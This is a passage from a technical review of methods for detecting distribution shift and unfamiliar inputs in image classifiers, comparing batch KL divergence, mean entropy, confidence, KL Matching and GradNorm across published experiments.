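The calculations in the previous section ignored sampling error, but a monitor has to work with a limited number of images. To find out how many images are enough, researchers deliberately shift images, for example by adding noise or removing a class, and count how often a detector raises an alarm. Sampling error affects mean entropy and batch KL very differently, which matters when interpreting the results.

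### How far each measure moves by chance

Suppose a monitor counts the predicted labels of n independent images and knows the reference distribution exactly. Even without a shift, the counts differ a little from their expected values, so batch KL is positive. When the differences are small,

2n × KL ≈ Σ (O_k − E_k)² / E_k

where O_k is the number of images that receive label k and E_k = n r(k) is the number expected. The right-hand side is Pearson's chi-squared statistic. The variance of O_k is E_k(1 − r(k)), so term k averages 1 − r(k), and the K terms together average K − 1. If every class expects at least five images or so, 2n times KL approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Chance alone then gives an average KL of (K − 1)/2n. For 10 classes and 1,000 images this is 0.0045, and 5% of normal batches exceed 0.0085.

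For 1,000 classes and 1,000 images, the formula gives an average of 0.50, but the approximation is poor because there is only one image per class on average. If the classes are equally common, the true average is about 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The chi-squared distribution would put the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate at 0.54, so the test would falsely flag about 98% of normal batches. A threshold taken from resampled normal batches avoids this problem because it does not depend on the formula.

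Unlike batch KL, mean entropy averages to its true value over many normal batches, whatever the batch size. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual entropies divided by √n, where n is the number of images in the batch. With K classes, entropies lie between 0 and ln K, so their standard deviation is at most half of ln K. For a batch of 1,000 images, the standard error is therefore at most 0.036 nats with 10 classes and 0.109 with 1,000 classes. Going from 10 to 1,000 classes triples this bound but raises the chance level of batch KL more than a hundredfold.

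Having many classes also makes a change in any one of them harder to detect. If one of 1,000 equally common classes disappears, the true value of batch KL is 0.001, and a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 57,000 images to detect the loss 80% of the time. An operator who knows which class matters can instead count its images in a batch of 3,000, since a class with a share of 0.001 has only a 5% chance of being absent from that many normal images. The operator can also merge the 1,000 labels into, say, ten groups. This lowers the chance level to that of a ten-class problem but hides shifts between classes in the same group.

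Averaging softmax vectors instead of counting labels reduces the sampling error. In the three-class example with a confidence of 0.90 and equally common labels, averaging multiplies the chance level of batch KL by 0.85², or 0.72. A threshold calculated for counts would give a false alarm rate of 1.6% instead of 5%. The signal from a small label shift shrinks by the same factor, so once the threshold is corrected, averaging doesn't change how easy the shift is to detect.

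### Empty classes and smoothing

A class with no images in the new batch adds nothing to KL(batch ‖ reference) but makes KL(reference ‖ batch) infinite. With 1,000 equally common classes, a typical batch of 1,000 images has no images from about 368 of them, so KL(reference ‖ batch) is infinite practically every time. With 10 equally common classes, it is infinite for about 5% of batches of 50 images.

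In the usual direction, classes missing from the reference data cause the trouble. The common fix is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every reference count. The choice of constant matters. Suppose a classifier with 10 classes never predicted one of them on 10,000 reference images, then predicts it once in a batch of 1,000. With a constant of 1, that image adds 0.0023 to batch KL. With a constant of 0.001, it adds 0.0092, which is more than the threshold of 0.0085.

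Smoothing the batch as well can distort the result more. Adding 1 to the count of each of 1,000 classes in a batch of 1,000 images doubles the total count, so a batch whose images all have the same label would appear to have only about half of them in that class. Whatever the constant, the operator should use the same one when setting the threshold, so that normal and new batches go through the same calculation.

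### The price of a second test

A monitor that raises an alarm when either mean entropy or batch KL crosses its threshold has a higher false alarm rate than either test alone. If each test has a rate of 5%, the combined rate is 9.75% when the tests are independent and at most 10% when they are not. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted combined rate by the number of tests, so a 5% limit allows each test 2.5%.

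With two tests, this correction reduces sensitivity only slightly. A two-sided test of mean entropy needs about a fifth more images to reach an 80% detection rate, and the threshold for batch KL with 10 classes and 1,000 images rises from 0.0085 to 0.0095. Using both measures lets the monitor detect shifts that one of them would miss at any batch size. The second test is less worthwhile if its measure adds little, as when mean entropy is paired with the KL divergence of each softmax vector from the uniform distribution, which contains the same information.

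### Average confidence on unfamiliar animals

In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2018) ran one of the early large experiments on batches. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes: MobileNet25, SqueezeNet, ResNet50, VGG19 and NASNetAlarge. The reference set was ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the normal batches came from its 100,000 test images.

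The paper's detectors were based mainly on confidence. A mean-confidence test, the closest of them to a test of mean entropy, raises an alarm when a batch's average confidence is too low. A two-sided version also raises one when the average is too high. The paper's own method, KS(conf), applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to all the confidences in the batch. It replaces each confidence with the share of reference images that have a lower one. On normal data these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test measures the largest departure from that pattern. With 1,000 images and a false alarm rate of 1%, a departure of 0.051 triggers an alarm, regardless of the number of classes.

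Sun and Lampert also tried a chi-squared test on counts of predicted labels, which was the test in their experiment most similar to batch KL. They dropped it because it raised far too many false alarms on normal images, which they attribute to having too few images per class. For a single image, Pearson's statistic is 1/r − 1, where r is the reference share of the predicted label. With 1,000 classes, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 1,074, so even an ordinary photograph triggers an alarm if its predicted label has a share below 0.093%, only slightly less than the average share of 0.1%.

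Such a failure comes from the threshold, so it is little evidence of whether label counts are informative. Sun and Lampert set the thresholds of their better mean-confidence tests by resampling normal batches, and the same procedure would have corrected the label-count test. In the journal version, *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019), they argue that KL divergence cannot be estimated reliably from finite samples without further assumptions and may be infinite. But they were choosing a way to compare distributions of confidence, which varies continuously. For a fixed list of classes, KL divergence can be estimated if the batch is large enough relative to the number of classes.

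The shifted data were photographs of ten animal species that are not among ImageNet's classes. The detection rates below are from the preprint and are averages over the five networks, for batches of 1,000 images of one species and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Species | Mean confidence, falls only | Mean confidence, falls and rises | KS(conf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bobcat | 0% | 100% | 100% |
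| Blue whale | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Sheep | 1% | 65% | 100% |

The journal version gives somewhat different averages. The two-sided test detected 43% of blue whale batches and 80% of sheep batches, and the one-sided test detected neither. The methods rank in the same order in both versions.

The networks were less confident on bats, as would be expected for an unseen class. On bobcats, all five networks were more confident than on normal images, so a test that looked only for a fall in confidence missed every batch. Sun and Lampert call this unexpected and do not identify the cause. A bobcat is a kind of lynx, and the likely cause is that ImageNet has a class for lynxes, which gave the networks a suitable label even without one for bobcats. A batch of clear pictures of one easily recognised animal may well also be easier to classify than ImageNet's usual mixture. ImageNet also has classes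 for grey whales and rams, but none for bats. The pattern is not perfect, since all the tests detected horses even though ImageNet has a class for sorrel horses.

On blue whales, the preprint's results for individual networks are more informative than the average across networks. The one-sided test detected every batch with ResNet50 and none with the other four networks, so average confidence fell only with ResNet50. It rose with MobileNet25, SqueezeNet and NASNetAlarge, and the two-sided test detected every batch. With VGG19, the two-sided test detected no batches, while KS(conf) detected all of them. VGG19's average confidence had stayed close to normal while the distribution of confidence changed, as in the earlier example of three cameras.

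Mixing the species made them easier to detect. In the journal version, the one-sided test detected 99% of batches drawn from all ten species, although it missed four of them completely when each was tested alone. The classifier had low confidence on bats and some other animals, which presumably pulled down the average for the mixed batches. A detector that works on a varied set of unfamiliar images may therefore still fail on one particular kind.

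Batch KL would probably have detected the bobcats easily. If a network labelled all of them "lynx", a class with a reference share of 0.001, batch KL would be ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the network spread them evenly over 50 labels, batch KL would still be 3.0, compared with a chance level of about 0.57. If only 50 of 1,000 images were bobcats and all received the same label, batch KL would rise by roughly 0.15, which is several times the standard deviation of chance variation. Sun and Lampert did not run this test, so these figures depend on the labels assumed here.

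### A confident answer to random pixels

Sun and Lampert also damaged ImageNet's test images to imitate camera faults. For each fault, the journal version reports the smallest batch size at which KS(conf) detected the shift in all 10,000 batches, at a false alarm rate of 1%. For moderate blur, this size was 30 images with SqueezeNet and VGG19, 50 with ResNet50, 100 with MobileNet25 and 300 with NASNetAlarge. Moderate sensor noise required 300 images with the two smallest networks and 10,000 with NASNetAlarge. Flipping the images left to right changed the confidences so little that batches of 10,000 images were not enough for any network.

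A network whose confidence hardly changes may still be accurate, or it may be confidently wrong, so these differences do not rank the networks by accuracy on damaged images. NASNetAlarge, the most accurate of the five on normal images, became confidently wrong as the researchers turned more of each image's pixels black or white at random. With up to 60% of pixels changed, the network became less confident, and KS(conf) needed only 30 images to detect the shift. At 80%, its confidences returned to nearly their normal distribution, and the test needed 1,000 images. When every pixel was random, NASNetAlarge labelled every image "window screen" and was on average more confident than on real photographs.

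This fault destroys all the information in the image, but a monitor that flags only rising entropy would probably miss it. The fault is much easier to detect in the predicted class distribution, because every image gets the label "window screen". If that label normally makes up about one prediction in 1,000, batch KL reaches 6.9 nats, and even a handful of images that all get it would be very unusual.

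### Softmax vectors against predicted labels

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, compares more kinds of detector on smaller problems. They trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both datasets have 10 classes. The shifts included random noise, combinations of rotation, movement and zoom, adversarial changes (small alterations calculated to mislead the network), and the removal of images from class 0. They tested most shifts at several strengths, affecting 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images.

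Two of their detectors, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on softmax entries and the chi-squared test on predicted labels, use only the classifier's outputs. Averaged over all the shifts on both data sets, with a significance level of 0.05, they had these detection rates:

| Images in batch | Softmax vectors | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 12% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% |
| 500 | 65% | 40% |
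| 1,000 | 70% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% |

The softmax test performed best overall, ahead of tests on the images themselves and networks trained to tell old images from new ones. Lipton and colleagues had proved that classifier outputs are enough to detect label shift, and in these experiments the outputs were also enough to detect many other shifts.

Rabanser and colleagues tested neither mean entropy nor KL divergence directly. Their chi-squared test on labels closely approximates batch KL computed from label counts, because with 10 classes the two statistics are nearly the same for small changes. Their softmax test does not match either measure as closely. It responds to changes in confidence and in the mix of labels, but it uses the distribution of every softmax entry, not an average. It outperformed the label test, which shows that softmax vectors contain useful information that label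 counts discard. Mean entropy recovers some of that information, but the experiment does not measure how much.

The ranking also depends on the choice of shifts, most of which alter the images while leaving the true class shares alone. The softmax test's own results varied greatly between them:

| Imposed shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
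| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Weak rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Removal from class 0 | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Class 0 only, some images altered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low rates for weak noise do not necessarily count against the test. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is practically invisible if pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual, and should not affect a classifier.

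### Why removing one class is hard to detect

The softmax test was poor at detecting the removal of images from class 0, even though this is close to a pure label shift, the case for which batch KL has the strongest guarantee. The test's arithmetic explains most of this result. Suppose a perfect classifier has 10 equally common classes. Normally 10% of images have a high value in the first softmax entry. If class 0 disappears, none do, so the largest possible gap between the cumulative curves of that entry is 0.10. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each entry to 0.005. At that level, the threshold for 300 images in Sun and Lampert's table is a gap of 0.099, so the test needs about 300 images to detect the loss of a whole class.

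If only half of the class disappears, the gap is 0.047 and the test needs about 1,300 images. If a tenth disappears, it needs about 36,000. The reported detection rate was 7% with 200 images, 33% with 500, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. This rate appears to be an average over removing 10%, 50% and 100% of the class. If so, it fits the estimates well, because one of the three cases becomes detectable between 200 and 500 images and another between 1,000 and 10,000.

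Batch KL from label counts should do better here than the softmax test, because it combines the changes in all ten classes into one number, whereas the softmax test examines each entry separately and has to be corrected for running ten tests. When the whole class disappears, the true value of batch KL is ln(10/9), or 0.105, and about 60 images give a detection rate of 80% at a false alarm rate of 5%. Pearson's chi-squared test, which Rabanser and colleagues used for labels, needs about 105 images. Batch KL needs about 500 images when half the class is removed, and more than 16,000 when a tenth of it is removed.

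These figures assume a perfect classifier and a known reference, and the summary in *Failing Loudly* does not break down the label test by kind of shift. Still, they suggest that the paper's overall ranking is not a good reason to dismiss label counts, which are good at detecting a change in which classes appear even though they are poor at detecting blur or noise.

### Entropy in windows of ImageNet images

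*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) compares a detector based on mean entropy with the softmax test from *Failing Loudly* and a new method the paper introduces. The entropy detector computes the entropy of every image in a window and in the reference set, then compares the two averages with a t-test. The experiments used ImageNet with ResNet50, MobileNetV3-S and ViT-T, a small vision transformer. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two collections of difficult natural photographs.

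The new method also uses entropy, but not its average. It chooses ten entropy thresholds from the reference data. For each threshold, it calculates a lower bound on the share of normal images whose entropy is below it, a share the paper calls coverage. If the share in a new window falls below the bound, the shortfall counts towards an alarm. For ResNet50, the AUROC values over all shifts were:

| Images in window | Mean entropy | Softmax vectors | Coverage |
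|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For small windows on ImageNet, these results replace the earlier recommendation to use the softmax test. With 500 or more images, the two methods are about equal. Mean entropy did relatively better on the other networks. At 1,000 images, its AUROC was 0.98 on MobileNetV3-S and 0.97 on ViT-T, slightly below the softmax test. The evaluation used 15 random splits of the data, so small differences may be noise. On ViT-T, for example, the softmax test's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.82 when the window grew from 20 to 50 images.

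The averages again hide large differences between shifts. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that ResNet-50 networks tend to misclassify. With ResNet50 as the classifier, mean entropy, the softmax test and the coverage method all detected this shift perfectly from 10 images. Mean entropy was much worse at detecting a weak adversarial change that lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about five percentage points. Its AUROC was 0.64 with 1,000 images, while the softmax test and the coverage method both reached 1.00.

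ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, shows why the average can miss a shift that the full distribution reveals. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, 0.54 and 0.52 with 100, 200 and 500 images, little better than guessing, while the coverage method reached 0.99 with 50 images. In one window of 1,000 images, the share of images met the bound at a coverage of 90% but fell below it at lower coverages, furthest at around 40%. The window therefore had no excess of very uncertain predictions but lacked very certain ones. Such a shift towards the middle of the range can leave the average almost unchanged. ImageNet-O is also unusually hard for detectors that rely on uncertainty, because its pictures were selected from those on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident.

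Bar-Shalom and colleagues count only shortfalls in coverage, so their method misses a shift that makes every prediction more confident, as the bobcats did. In that case, more images than usual fall below each entropy threshold, which breaks no bound and raises no alarm. A two-sided version would also need upper bounds. They do not report results for this kind of shift separately.

Their method is also fast, because it keeps only ten thresholds and bounds and does not need the reference images again. In a simulation with a million reference images, one detection took about 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the softmax test. Much of the difference arises because the softmax test makes a new comparison with the whole reference set for each of 1,000 softmax entries. KS(conf) sorts its reference confidences once and reuses them, and a monitor of mean entropy or batch KL can likewise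 store a summary of the reference.

### Training a network to disagree

All these detectors use the classifier's outputs as they are. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, presents Detectron, which trains additional classifiers to test batches of only a few dozen images. Each new classifier must agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the batch. If the batch resembles the training data, these two demands conflict and disagreement stays low. If the batch differs, the new classifier can disagree more often. Detectron first measures disagreement on unseen normal images, then raises an alarm if the new batch produces more.

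The loss that encourages disagreement with a label y is the average of −ln p(k) over the N − 1 other classes, where p is the new classifier's softmax vector. Up to a constant, this equals KL(u ‖ p), where u is the uniform distribution over those other classes. KL divergence is used here to train the classifier, not to measure drift. The loss is lowest when p assigns zero probability to y and equal probability to each of the other classes.

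Ginsberg and colleagues claim the best detection rates known at the time for samples of 10, 20 and 50 images, at a significance level of 0.05. Their image tests used CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected counterpart to the CIFAR-10 test set, and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The slides presenting the work do not compare the method with a mean-entropy detector, so it is unclear from them how much of the gain could be achieved by using entropy better. The method also requires training new networks for a batch, so it suits occasional checks on a small, valuable sample better than hourly monitoring. The researchers list a shorter running time as future work.

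### From separate batches to a stream

Most of the experiments above test separate batches of independently drawn images, whereas a monitor repeatedly tests the stream of images from a camera. If the batches are independent and each has a 1% false alarm rate, hourly testing has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in a day and an over 80% chance in a week.

Sequential tests limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole stream to α. One simple version gives the batch at position t a share of 6α/(π²t²), and these shares never add up to more than α. For α = 5%, the first batch has a false alarm rate of 3.0% and the 24th has a rate of 0.005%. The thresholds become stricter with time, so a later shift has to be larger or last longer to trigger an alarm.

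A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting changes better than testing each batch separately. After every batch, the monitor subtracts the normal average and a small allowance from the score and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Suppose mean entropy is normally 0.394 and the allowance is 0.01. A lasting rise to 0.414 may be too small to trigger an alarm in any single batch, but it adds about 0.01 to the total per batch. The same procedure works for batch KL if the normal average includes the KL expected by chance, such as 0.0045 for 10 classes and 1,000 images. The operator usually sets the alarm threshold to give an acceptable average time between false alarms, rather than a fixed false-alarm rate per batch.

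Successive images from a camera are also rarely independent. A 1,000-frame video made up of groups of 30 nearly identical frames contains only about 33 independent pictures. For 10 classes, this raises the chance level of batch KL from 0.0045 to about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.0085 would trigger an alarm on practically every normal batch. The standard error of mean entropy also grows, by a factor of about √30, or 5.5. Sun and Lampert leave correlated images to future work, as do Rabanser and colleagues. A practical precaution is to set thresholds by resampling whole stretches of normal video instead of single frames, so that the resampled batches contain the same repetition as the stream.

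Sun and Lampert simulated a frozen camera by filling each batch with copies of one image. KS(conf) detected this reliably in batches of 30 or more images, because identical confidences cannot match a spread-out reference distribution. With 1,000 copies of an ordinary ImageNet picture, the one-sided mean-confidence test detected 40% of the batches and the two-sided test 96%. The confidence of a single normal picture usually lies well above or below the narrow range in which averages of 1,000 different pictures fall. Batch KL from label counts would be most sensitive to this kind of shift. Every image has the same label, so the KL is ln(1/r), where r is that label's reference share, or 2.3 nats with 10 equally common classes.

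## Scores for single unfamiliar images

Some decisions concern a single image. For example, a hospital may want to send an unusual scan to a radiologist without waiting for 1,000 more scans to find out whether the stream has shifted. Most research on this task tries to detect images from classes that were not in the training data. Entropy can be used unchanged because it is computed from each image's softmax vector, but KL divergence must be adapted because a single image has no predicted class distribution apart from that vector.

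Batch KL works badly on a single image. At the clinic in the earlier examples, the predicted shares on normal data are 80% healthy, 5% pneumonia and 15% other. If the classifier is certain about an X-ray, its KL divergence from these shares is −ln r, where r is the share of the predicted label. An X-ray labelled healthy scores 0.22 and one labelled pneumonia scores 3.00, however typical they are, so the score measures only how rare the label is. If all labels were equally common, the score would give the same information as entropy. A useful KL score needs a stored template for each class, containing the softmax vector that an ordinary image of that class gets.

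### Confidence and entropy

The simplest detector flags an image when its confidence falls below a threshold. Benchmarks usually list this detector as MSP, for maximum softmax probability. An entropy detector flags an image when its entropy exceeds a threshold. With two classes, both detectors rank images identically, because confidence determines entropy. With three or more, they can disagree. The vector (0.50, 0.50, 0) has lower confidence than (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), but it also has lower entropy (0.693 versus 0.950). A confidence detector therefore ranks the first image as more suspicious, while an entropy detector ranks the second as more suspicious.

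Both scores work less well when many classes are similar. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that ImageNet classifiers spread probability over classes that look alike, so an ordinary image can get a low confidence because its exact class is hard to determine. If a classifier divides its probability evenly among five breeds of dog, the confidence is 0.20 and the entropy is 1.61 nats, even if the image is an ordinary picture of a dog.

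A classifier may split its probability among similar classes, such as five animal breeds, so that none of them gets much. MaxLogit addresses this by using the largest logit as the score. Logits are the numbers the network computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If all five breeds have high logits, the largest one is still high.

They tested both scores on Species, a collection of over 700,000 photographs of plants, animals and other organisms that have no class in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. With a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-21K, confidence had an average AUROC of only 54.6%, compared with 63.2% for MaxLogit. For six of the ten groups of organisms, including fish and mammals, the AUROC of confidence was below 50%, which means the network was usually more confident on the unfamiliar species than on ordinary images, as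 Sun and Lampert's networks were on bobcats.

### KL Matching

KL Matching is the name of the method, described earlier, in which Hendrycks and colleagues compare a softmax vector with one template per predicted label. Building the templates d_k requires validation images but not their correct labels. The score of a new image with softmax vector p is

min over k of D(p ‖ d_k)

and a high score means that the vector resembles none of the templates.

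Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and truck, and the template for cat is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Ordinary cats look a little like dogs and hardly at all like trucks. A new image gets (0.90, 0.01, 0.09). Its confidence is 0.90 and its entropy 0.358, exactly the same as for the template. The KL divergence is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.90) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.09) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.01) = 0.08 ln 9 = 0.176

and the other two templates would be much further away. KL Matching can therefore detect a "cat" that looks slightly like a truck, which confidence and entropy cannot.

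Whether 0.176 is high enough for an alarm depends on how much the outputs for ordinary cat images vary around their average. If half of these images get (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) and the other half get (0.81, 0.175, 0.015), the template is still (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and the two groups score 0.076 and 0.037. The new image scores well above both, but it might not stand out if ordinary cat images varied more.

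Templates also help with classes that are always hard to tell apart. If ordinary images of one breed typically get (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), a new image with that vector has a high entropy of 0.856 but a KL score of zero. Conversely, an image assigned to this breed with complete certainty has a KL score of ln 2, or 0.693, although it would look normal by both confidence and entropy.

The same property can be a disadvantage when normal predictions are already very confident. Suppose the template gives the predicted class 0.97, and the classifier divides the remaining probability for new images among the other classes in the same proportions as the template. An image with a confidence of 1 then scores 0.030, and any image with a confidence between about 0.92 and 1 scores less. If most ordinary images have a confidence close to 1, KL Matching gives them a higher score than an unfamiliar image with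 a confidence of 0.95, whereas a confidence detector would rank them correctly. A score computed only from the softmax vector cannot detect a raccoon image whose softmax vector is typical of a fox.

In the original experiments, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, KL Matching had a mean AUROC of 88.7% over six kinds of unfamiliar image, compared with 87.2% for MaxLogit and 85.2% for confidence. (The six figures for confidence average 83.8%, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.) Three of the six kinds were artificial, and the largest gain was on computer-generated blobs, from 80% to 99%. On Places365 photographs of scenes, KL Matching and confidence both had an AUROC of 79%, but when set to detect 95% of the scenes, KL Matching falsely flagged 72% of ordinary images and confidence flagged 64%. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred MaxLogit, which performs similarly and needs no validation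 data.

### GradNorm and the direction of KL

GradNorm, the method introduced in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, avoids class templates by using the uniform distribution u. It starts from

D(u ‖ p) = −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln p(k)

which is the direction that does not duplicate entropy. It gives every logarithm the same weight, 1/K, whereas entropy weights each one by its own probability.

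Entropy and D(u ‖ p) can rank images in opposite orders. The probability vector (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.394 and a D(u ‖ p) of 0.934, while (0.70, 0.299, 0.001) has an entropy of 0.618 and a D(u ‖ p) of 1.725. The second image is more uncertain by entropy, but D(u ‖ p) places it further from uniform and so makes it appear more normal, entirely because the third class has a probability of 0.001.

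Writing the divergence in terms of the logits z_k shows what it measures instead:

D(u ‖ p) = ln Σ exp(z_k) − average logit − ln K

When one logit is well above the others, the first term approximately equals that logit. D(u ‖ p) is then roughly the largest logit minus the average logit, minus a constant, so it is more similar to MaxLogit than to entropy.

GradNorm does not use this divergence as its score. It calculates how quickly the divergence would change with each weight in the network's last layer, and adds up the absolute values of these gradients. The sum simplifies to

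(Σ |x_i|) × (Σ |p(k) − 1/K|)

where x_i are the activations that enter the last layer. A high value suggests an ordinary image. The logarithms have disappeared, and the second factor is just the total absolute difference between the softmax vector and the uniform distribution. If only the predicted class has a probability above 1/K, this factor equals twice the confidence minus 2/K, so it ranks images exactly as confidence does. The first factor, the total activation, contains information that the softmax vector does not.

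Experiments with a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet tested the factors separately. Averaged over four collections of unfamiliar photographs, the total activation had an AUROC of 74.7%, the output factor 81.7% and their product 86.3%, compared with 79.3% for confidence. Using D(u ‖ p) as the score was clearly worse than GradNorm. The improvement thus came from combining the output with the activations, so it is little evidence that KL divergence scores outputs better than confidence does.

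*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration* also starts from the KL divergence between the softmax vector and the uniform distribution. It derives one score from the length of the activation vector, meant to detect covariate shift, and another from the vector's angle, meant to detect unseen classes, which it calls "concept shift". In practice the two scores often change together, because noise in an image also makes its class more ambiguous.

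### Near and far unseen classes

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods under the same conditions in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They divided unfamiliar images into near and far groups. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near group contains small photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. On ImageNet, they formed the groups according to how well detectors performed, which means far images are easier to detect there partly by definition.

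The classifier for ImageNet-1K was a ResNet-50, and the others were ResNet-18 networks. ImageNet-1K is the standard version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 uses 200 of them. The AUROC values below are averages over the collections in each group.

| Classifier trained on | Unseen classes | Confidence | KL Matching | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
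| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 82.7% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 76.6% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 76.2% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 80.8% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0% | 76.6% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2% | 87.6% | 90.3% |

KL Matching was worse than confidence on the three smaller problems and slightly better with 1,000 classes. This fits its purpose of handling classes that look alike, since a larger set of classes contains more of them. Its poor result on CIFAR-10 is probably due to the network's very confident predictions. The network classified 95% of ordinary images correctly, so most of its templates must have put nearly all the probability on one class. With such templates, KL Matching can rate the most confident images as unusual. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

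GradNorm had the highest AUROC of the three on far images for ImageNet-1K and the lowest everywhere else. On CIFAR-10 it was barely better than guessing. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 89.6% on the far ImageNet-1K images, close to GradNorm's, and 76.5% on the near ones. For this classifier, the templates of KL Matching therefore offer no clear advantage over a single logit.

The group averages also hide differences between individual collections, which *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports separately. On SSB-hard, a near collection for ImageNet-1K, confidence from a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 72.1% and an FPR95 of 74.5%. Very different images are not always easier to detect: for CIFAR-100, the AUROC of confidence was 78.5% and 82.1% on the two near collections and between 76.1% and 79.2% on the four far ones.

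The comparison by Zhang and colleagues does not include Shannon entropy. The nearest substitute is GEN, a generalised entropy that gives more weight to small probabilities. *RankOOD* (2025) lists results for GEN and confidence on the near and far collections that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet. GEN scored 55.2% on near images and 32.1% on far ones, while confidence scored 54.8% and 35.4%. These appear to be FPR95 values, for which lower is better, so GEN had a small advantage on far images and none on near ones. Shannon entropy may behave differently, but these results give no reason to expect it to be much better than confidence at recognising near unseen classes.

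A KL score can also compare two outputs from the same network, instead of comparing one output with a template or the uniform distribution. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) computes the KL divergence between a network's normal output for an image and its output for the same image with slightly different weights. One version of the detector then scores these values by their distance from their nearest neighbours. This version was better than confidence on far unseen classes and worse on near ones. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 85.2% on near classes and 93.9% on far ones, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for confidence. For CIFAR-100, it was 76.9% and 86.2%, compared with 80.3% and 77.8%. The method has to run the network repeatedly.

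### Unfamiliar classes or poor image quality

In the benchmark above, all the ordinary images are as clear as those used to develop the classifier. But a system that should reject unknown objects may still need to accept a blurred image of a known object, such as a dog. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated their test after adding corrupted photographs, drawings and other renderings, and a newly collected ImageNet test set to the ordinary images. The detector had to accept all of these and still reject unseen classes.

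With these images included, the AUROC of confidence on ImageNet-1K fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near unseen classes and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far ones. GradNorm's AUROC fell from 73.0% to 62.7% and from 90.3% to 83.5%, respectively. Low confidence can result from a poor picture of a familiar object or a clear picture of an unfamiliar one, and the score does not distinguish between them. This may not matter to an operator who wants to detect any kind of shift, but one who wants to find new species on a wildlife camera would have to check many blurred images of familiar animals such as deer.

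### Tuning a combination of scores

KL Matching and confidence respond to different properties of a softmax vector, so combining them is natural. Developers often choose the weights of the combined score by testing on known examples of unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang (2026) show in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that this can greatly exaggerate the benefit of combining the scores.

Combinations of scores were tested in two ways. In the usual test, the combination was fitted and tested on different images from the same unfamiliar collection. In the stricter test, the fitting data included no images from the collection used for testing. On CIFAR-100, a combination of 13 scores, all based on distances between an image's activations and the class averages, reached an AUROC of 85.2% in the usual test but 80.4% in the stricter one. A simple score without any fitting reached 80.8%, so the combination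 did not help on a new collection. On ImageNet-1K, the combination fell from 92.1% to 90.2%, still about one point better than the simple score.

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise particular collections rather than unfamiliar images in general. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection, as many papers do, did not cause this problem. Lee and Kang did not test a combination of entropy and KL Matching, but it too should be tested on collections that were not used to tune it. For example, if a developer tunes the weights on photographs of raccoons, the test should use other unseen animals.

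### KL between activation patterns

The blueprint method of Ponde and colleagues, described earlier, compares activations instead of softmax vectors. They tested it on versions of ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet, and built each blueprint from 100 images. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 activations per image. The method rescales the activations to sum to 1, which removes the total activation. GradNorm uses that total along with the output, so the two methods use different information from the same layer.

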